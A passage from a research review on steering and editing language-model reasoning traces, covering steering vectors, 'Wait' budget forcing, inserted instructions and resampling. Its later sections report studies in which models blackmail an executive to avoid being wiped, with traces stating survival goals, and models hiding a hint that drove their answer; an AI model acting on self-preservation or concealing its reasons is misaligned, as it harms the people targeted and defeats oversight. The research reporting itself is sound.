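Steering vectors make the model less likely to start a check. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead disabled the components that determine a check's result. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After each attempt, the trained model writes either "this works" or "not" followed by the target number.

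Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers found that 33 of the model's 576 heads attended substantially to the target number in the prompt when the model had reached a correct solution. Turning off three of them, all in layer 17, disabled verification almost completely.

The test used 300 problems that the model had solved and correctly confirmed. Without the three heads, the model still found correct solutions but marked them as wrong and kept trying other combinations. Disabling this check therefore made the reasoning longer, because the model needed that confirmation to finish. This agrees with the finding on Qwen3-1.7B that the closing marker becomes likely only when a stated answer matches the one the model has computed internally.

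A general reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, was harder to disrupt. After the researchers turned off 351 of its 1,920 heads, the model usually called a correct solution wrong at first, then wrote "Wait", recalculated and accepted it. This may mean that the larger model has several ways to verify a result. The study covers only tasks where the prompt contains the value to check against. Most mathematics problems do not include that value, and checking a proof or a factual claim may rely on other components.

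### Side effects

The right steering strength differs between models, and going slightly above it can cause problems. VERS worked on Qwen3-235B-A22B at α = 1.5, but at α = 2 the model hit the token limit in 39% of responses. On the competition problems, the 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its responses at full strength. This switching also affects the measurements, because a count of English reflection words misses checks in Chinese.

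A vector can shorten reasoning in ways that have little to do with checks. In a small test on 150 questions, Vitenko compared *N* with a vector made the usual way, from average activations. Both removed about 90% of the paragraphs with reflection words, but *N* shortened the typical trace by 55% and the other vector by 27%. *N* must therefore also affect how the model writes the rest of its solution. A survey, *Don't Overthink It* (2025), describes work that predicted the number of reasoning tokens from the activations for the question alone. Vectors made from long and short responses may therefore partly encode the expected length or difficulty.

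A steering vector made from one kind of task can improve performance on another. SEAL's vector from MATH problems raised R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's programming score from 18.5% to 28.5% with greedy decoding, while a vector made from programming problems raised it to only 23.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the MATH vector is more general because MATH covers a wider range of problems. But VERS shows that transfer to harder problems can fail even within mathematics, and Vitenko tested only mathematics.

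The benchmarks for SEAL, state-conditioned steering and VERS cover mathematics, science, programming and common-sense questions. They do not test whether steering for shorter reasoning changes how often a model refuses harmful requests or makes false statements. This is worth testing because other researchers have controlled refusals by steering, as Zhang and colleagues note. A VERS vector at full strength is as long as the activation. If it had a cosine similarity of 0.1 with a refusal direction, it would shift the activation along that direction by a tenth of the activation's length at every paragraph break. Measuring the similarity would be easy, but running a refusal benchmark with and without steering would be more reliable, since later layers can turn a small shift into a large change.

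In the Countdown experiment, Lee and colleagues found a direction that separates correct attempts from incorrect ones, and adding it could make the model falsely write that it had found a solution. They chose this direction to control the model's verdict on its own attempt, and a vector for shorter reasoning may not resemble it. But both kinds of vector act on activations near the point where the model checks its work, so a test of efficiency steering should also count how often the model confirms a wrong result.

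## Writing text into the reasoning

Researchers can also steer reasoning by adding words to the prompt or the trace, which can make a model check its work more or less. They can therefore run the reverse of a suppression experiment by making the model check more and measuring whether it gets more answers right.

### Limits in the prompt

Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, told DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 to keep their reasoning under a limit, such as 100 tokens or 10 seconds. They compared this with batching, which puts several questions into one prompt. In Game of 24, the model combines given numbers to make 24. In Last Letter, it joins the last letters of several words. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of reasoning tokens per question, for 100 questions:

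| Prompt | R1, Game of 24 | R1, Last Letter | o1, Game of 24 | o1, Last Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question, no limit | 97% / 2,301 | 96% / 1,768 | 96% / 2,361 | 95% / 1,789 |
| Token limit | 85% / 1,256 | 92% / 852 | 45% / 1,952 | 77% / 1,607 |
| Time limit | 96% / 1,424 | 94% / 974 | 89% / 2,125 | 92% / 1,680 |
| Batch of 5 | 97% / 586 | 98% / 426 | 97% / 638 | 97% / 499 |
| Batch of 15 | 95% / 171 | 100% / 138 | 96% / 246 | 96% / 171 |

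On Game of 24, the token limit shortened DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by 45%, while batches of 15 puzzles shortened it by 93%. The limit shortened o1's reasoning by only 17%, yet accuracy fell from 96% to 45%. Too little reasoning probably didn't cause the drop, because o1 solved 96% of the puzzles in batches of 15 with an eighth as many tokens. The instruction must have disturbed something else, perhaps how o1 wrote its final answer.

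DeepSeek-R1 used 2,565 tokens (171 per puzzle) on a batch of 15 puzzles, hardly more than on one puzzle alone. The length of a trace therefore seems to depend partly on habit, not only on the work required. Across 13 benchmarks and both models, the effect was weaker, with a batch of 15 taking about 3.6 times as many reasoning tokens as a single question.

Batching also reduced rechecking. DeepSeek-R1 wrote "wait" 21 times when it solved five Game of 24 puzzles separately, and once when it solved them in one batch. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the model may imitate the brevity of its own first answers, but they did not test this.

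Average accuracy for o1 rose from 75.0% to 77.1% when it answered questions in batches of 15. Part of the gain arose because models given one question at a time sometimes reasoned until they ran out of tokens and gave no answer. DeepSeek-R1's reported gain is larger but less reliable, because some of its published scores appear to be in the wrong columns. Every batch contained questions from only one benchmark, so the results may not hold for batches that mix unrelated questions.

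### Why models ignore instructions about their reasoning

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions, each with an instruction that a program could check, such as avoiding commas or writing in Arabic. The models followed 57.3% of the instructions when they applied to the final answer, but only 15.6% when they applied to the reasoning. No model ever wrote its reasoning in capital letters or in JSON, a structured data format, when told to.

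Kwon and colleagues set the word limit at a length that 20% of a model's traces would meet without any instruction, so a model that ignored the limit would still appear to obey it about a fifth of the time. Any study of prompt limits needs a baseline like this, because some traces are short anyway.

The failures occur partly because models are poor at measuring their own output. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *s1* that their model could not reliably count tokens, even after they trained it to. When they limited the number of reasoning steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens as before.

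Another possible reason is that the prompt has little influence once the reasoning starts. Attention maps in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) show that, during reasoning, the models attended mostly to the trace itself and little to the prompt. This is only suggestive, since a token can strongly affect the output while receiving little attention.

Training probably contributes too. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer, so a model gains nothing by following instructions about how to reach it. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on artificial traces that followed such instructions, and its compliance rose from 11% to 27%.

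More detailed instructions may not help. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) gave models that reason about images the task of following a path through dots. Even with explicit directions for tracing the path, the models wrote longer reasoning and corrected themselves more often as the images became more crowded. Newer language models may follow instructions more closely, since AISI found them better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning.

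### Adding checks with "Wait"

Muennighoff and colleagues made the model s1-32B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from a Google model. They controlled the length of its reasoning with a method they call budget forcing. To shorten a trace, they insert the marker that ends the reasoning. To lengthen it, they block that marker when the model is about to produce it and insert "Wait" instead. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to answer. After the added "Wait", it read the word again and found three.

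Budget forcing raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. The gain levelled off after about six added "Wait"s, and blocking the marker too often could trap the model in a loop. The researchers also compared different words, blocking the marker twice in each case:

| Text added | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker not blocked | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
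| None | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Adding "Wait" led to one more correct answer on AIME than adding "Hmm". The clearest difference was on MATH500, where blocking the marker without adding a word led to 14 fewer correct answers. Forcing a model to continue is therefore not enough to make it check its work.

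In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) repeated the test on AIME 2024 with s1 and four other models. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 77.8% whether "Wait" was added zero, one or two times. Each "Wait" left about 98% of its answers unchanged. In 56% of cases, its response to the second "Wait" was word-for-word identical to its response to the first.

Some models opened with a phrase such as "Let's re-check this" and then repeated the same solution. s1's answers to a few problems switched between right and wrong, so its score depended on when Wu stopped adding "Wait". For the other four models, Wu added "Wait" after the complete response, which may prompt less rethinking than adding it inside an unfinished trace.

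In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) added "Wait" inside the reasoning traces of three distilled DeepSeek models. On GSM8K, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy rose from 82.2% with an average of 385 reasoning tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with 15,980. The other models and benchmarks followed the same pattern. However, the curves also include traces that the researchers cut short, so part of the rise may reflect the harm of stopping early rather than a benefit of adding "Wait".

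They propose that added reasoning mainly makes the answers more varied. In their simplified model, answers are points on a line, scattered around the model's typical answer with a standard deviation σ. The reward is a bell curve of width ρ around the right answer, at a distance *d* from the typical one. The expected reward is

exp(−*d*² / 2*S*) / √(2π*S*), where *S* = σ² + ρ²

The expected reward is highest when *S* = *d*². With *d* = 3 and ρ = 1, it is 0.030 for σ = 1, 0.081 for σ = 2.8 and 0.038 for σ = 10. So a model whose typical answer is wrong initially earns more reward as its guesses spread out, even though its reasoning has not improved. If its typical answer is right, *d* is zero and any extra variety lowers the expected reward.

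Ghosal and colleagues found that the 1.5B model's answers became more varied as they added "Wait". This fits their explanation but does not establish it, since repetition and new calculation errors could have the same effect. With 16,000 tokens, dividing the tokens among several independent rollouts and taking the most common answer was up to 22% more accurate than using one extended trace.

The timing of the added word may explain why it helps so little. In *Oops, Wait* (2026), a "wait" that comes before the right answer becomes likely tends to revise the reasoning, while one that comes afterwards mostly double-checks it. Budget forcing always acts when the model is about to stop, so it mostly produces late double-checks. Its poor results support cutting those checks, but they are little evidence about reflections that occur while the model is still working towards an answer.

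### Inserting instructions at chosen points

Inserted text can also contain a specific instruction. In Thinking Intervention, a program checks whether the latest tokens of the trace match any trigger string on a list. If they do, it adds a prepared sentence and the model continues from there. The trigger can be the marker that opens the trace, a word such as "Wait", or the closing marker. The sentence that EDS inserts to close a check is an intervention of this kind.

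*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* mainly tested this by inserting a sentence at the start of the reasoning. If the prompt forbids commas, for example, the sentence is "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." On IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with such rules, the insertion raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy by 6.7 points over the plain prompt. It beat a prompt that repeated the rule by 1.9 points, so most of the 6.7-point gain comes from the reminder and not from its place in the reasoning.

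Position mattered more on SEP, a benchmark that tests whether a model ignores an unrelated instruction hidden in the material it has to work on. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B ignored the instruction in 34.8% of cases with the plain prompt, 46.2% with a reminder in the prompt, 50.2% with a sentence in the trace and 66.4% with both. Its performance on the main task hardly changed.

The largest effect was on safety. XSTest contains 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous. Three distilled DeepSeek models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests. Beginning their reasoning with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised that rate by more than 40 percentage points. The share of harmless requests answered fell by less than 2 points for the two larger models and by more for the 7B model.

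The same sentence was less effective when inserted in the middle or near the end of the trace, perhaps because a long line of reasoning is hard to redirect. Longer safety instructions led to more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The paper also warns that public access to the trace could help attackers get around a model's safety measures, which gives companies a reason to block such edits.

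### Pausing for outside feedback

A prepared sentence cannot respond to what the model has written. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Scaling*, therefore pause the model for comments from another model or a person. Their method, Think-with-Me, works as follows:

1. The model reasons until it writes a transition word such as "wait".
2. An evaluator judges whether the reasoning so far is sound and whether it has reached a final answer.
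3. Depending on the two judgements, the evaluator tells the model to stop, continue, change direction or repair a step.
4. The program writes this feedback into the trace between special tags, and the model continues.
5. If the model has not finished after ten rounds, the program writes the closing marker.

The researchers chose transition words after studying R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 200 MATH500 problems. Continuing at these words raised accuracy if the model had not yet found the right answer and lowered it if the model already had. This result agrees with the distinction in *Oops, Wait* between early and late uses of the word.

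The evaluator in most tests was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the model it guided was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Wang and colleagues also trained the smaller model to respond to feedback, so the full method is not purely a test-time one. A version without this training shows what the feedback does by itself. Each cell gives accuracy and the average length of the trace in tokens, including the feedback:

| Benchmark | No feedback | Feedback only | Feedback and training |
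|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.7% / 1,110 | 88.1% / 323 | 95.8% / 322 |
| MATH500 | 84.1% / 1,864 | 75.2% / 1,191 | 90.6% / 1,082 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% / 3,375 | 33.8% / 2,151 | 73.9% / 1,998 |
| GPQA Diamond | 22.3% / 5,021 | 37.2% / 2,012 | 65.2% / 1,136 |
| LiveCodeBench | 22.3% / 6,306 | 28.0% / 1,509 | 34.9% / 1,249 |

Feedback alone reduced token use on every benchmark but lowered accuracy on MATH500 and AIME 2024. Its gain on GPQA Diamond probably has little to do with better reasoning. The unaided model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its responses must have contained no usable answer. The limit of about 8,000 tokens also favoured shorter traces.

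The published lengths are also inconsistent. Another table in the same paper gives 1,183 tokens for the full method on AIME 2024, and neither figure matches the 81% saving over QwQ-32B that the abstract reports.

The evaluator has ten times as many weights as the model it guides, and accuracy depends on its quality. On AIME 2024, the full method scored 63.3% with a 32B evaluator and 76.6% with Kimi K2, a larger model. Writing the feedback took 22 seconds per AIME 2024 problem, on top of 37 seconds for the reasoning. Human volunteers wrote much shorter comments, and accuracy was broadly similar on smaller samples, but they needed about a minute per problem on AIME 2025.

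### Removing a thought by resampling

Researchers can also remove a sentence from the reasoning to test whether the reason it states affects what the model does. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) does this in a scenario where a model manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model at 5 pm. Some models then threaten to expose the affair, and their traces contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." If concern for survival causes the blackmail, removing such sentences should make blackmail less common.

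Deleting a sentence once is a poor test, because the thought can return in other words. The emails about the wipe are still in the prompt, and so is the reasoning that led up to the sentence. The model can arrive at the same idea again a few lines later. The researchers therefore repeat the removal:

1. They cut the trace just before the chosen sentence and let the model continue.
2. If a sentence with a similar meaning appears later, they cut there and let the model continue again.
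3. The number of rounds before the idea stays away is the sentence's resilience.
4. They compare the final actions in continuations where the idea never returned with those that followed the original sentence.

They express the difference in actions as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*(*a*) · log(*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)), where *p*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* without the idea and *q*(*a*) is its probability with the idea. The divergence is zero if nothing changes. If there were only two possible actions and removing the idea lowered the rate of blackmail from 60% to 57%, the divergence would be about 0.002.

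Macar and colleagues tested four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B-A22B. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each model and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, disappearing after one to four rounds. Removing them changed the actions by only 0.001–0.003. Sentences that formed a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect.

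The method partly guarantees the result for plans, because a continuation in which no sentence resembles a blackmail plan is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever causes such plans. The result for self-preservation is more informative, since the model could easily blackmail someone without mentioning its survival. But it shows only that the written statements had little effect in this scenario. Macar and colleagues note that a concern for survival could still influence the model without appearing in the text.

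A trace of 100 sentences needs 10,000 continuations, not counting repeated removals, so the method suits research better than live monitoring.

### Why handwritten edits can mislead

Resampling can also add a sentence. To test the effect of doubt, for instance, Macar and colleagues sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those that expressed doubt. They compared these with handwritten sentences, sentences from other models and sentences the same model had written elsewhere.

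The sentences from outside the trace changed the rate of blackmail very little on average, while the resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Resampling is a fairer test of whether a kind of thought matters, because the model could plausibly have written the sentence at that point. A handwritten sentence may have no effect only because it does not fit the trace, which could lead a researcher to wrongly conclude that doubt has no influence.

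The comparison is imperfect because the researchers matched sentences by general meaning. A resampled sentence may also contain a specific reason that "But I'm not sure" lacks.

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the model's plan immediately afterwards in 64.7% of cases, almost as often as resampled ones (67.4%), but the final action usually stayed the same. A model can react to an inserted sentence and then return to its earlier plan, so the text just after an edit is a poor measure of whether the edit worked.

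This seems to conflict with XSTest, where one handwritten sentence changed refusals by 40 points. The most likely explanation is that the XSTest sentence came before any reasoning, whereas the blackmail edits came partway through a trace that already contained reasons for a different action. The tasks and models also differ, so position may not explain all of the gap.

### Changing the text without changing the behaviour

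The wording of a check is an equally poor guide to whether the model has checked anything. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), researchers read 1,002 traces from a task whose answer is a whole number. In 47 of them, the model described a verification but did not carry it out. Suppressing such passages would save tokens at no risk, and adding more of them, as inserting "Wait" sometimes does, would not make the answer more likely to be correct. A count of reflection words includes these passages along with real checks.

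Conversely, something can change the answer without appearing in the reasoning text. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 traces in which the model gave that answer but never mentioned the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from the opening part of each trace.

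The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was kept, even though the hint had been removed. The increase was usually gradual, so no single sentence was responsible. The hint had influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. An editor would therefore not find one bad sentence to delete, and the trace would not show that checks were missing.
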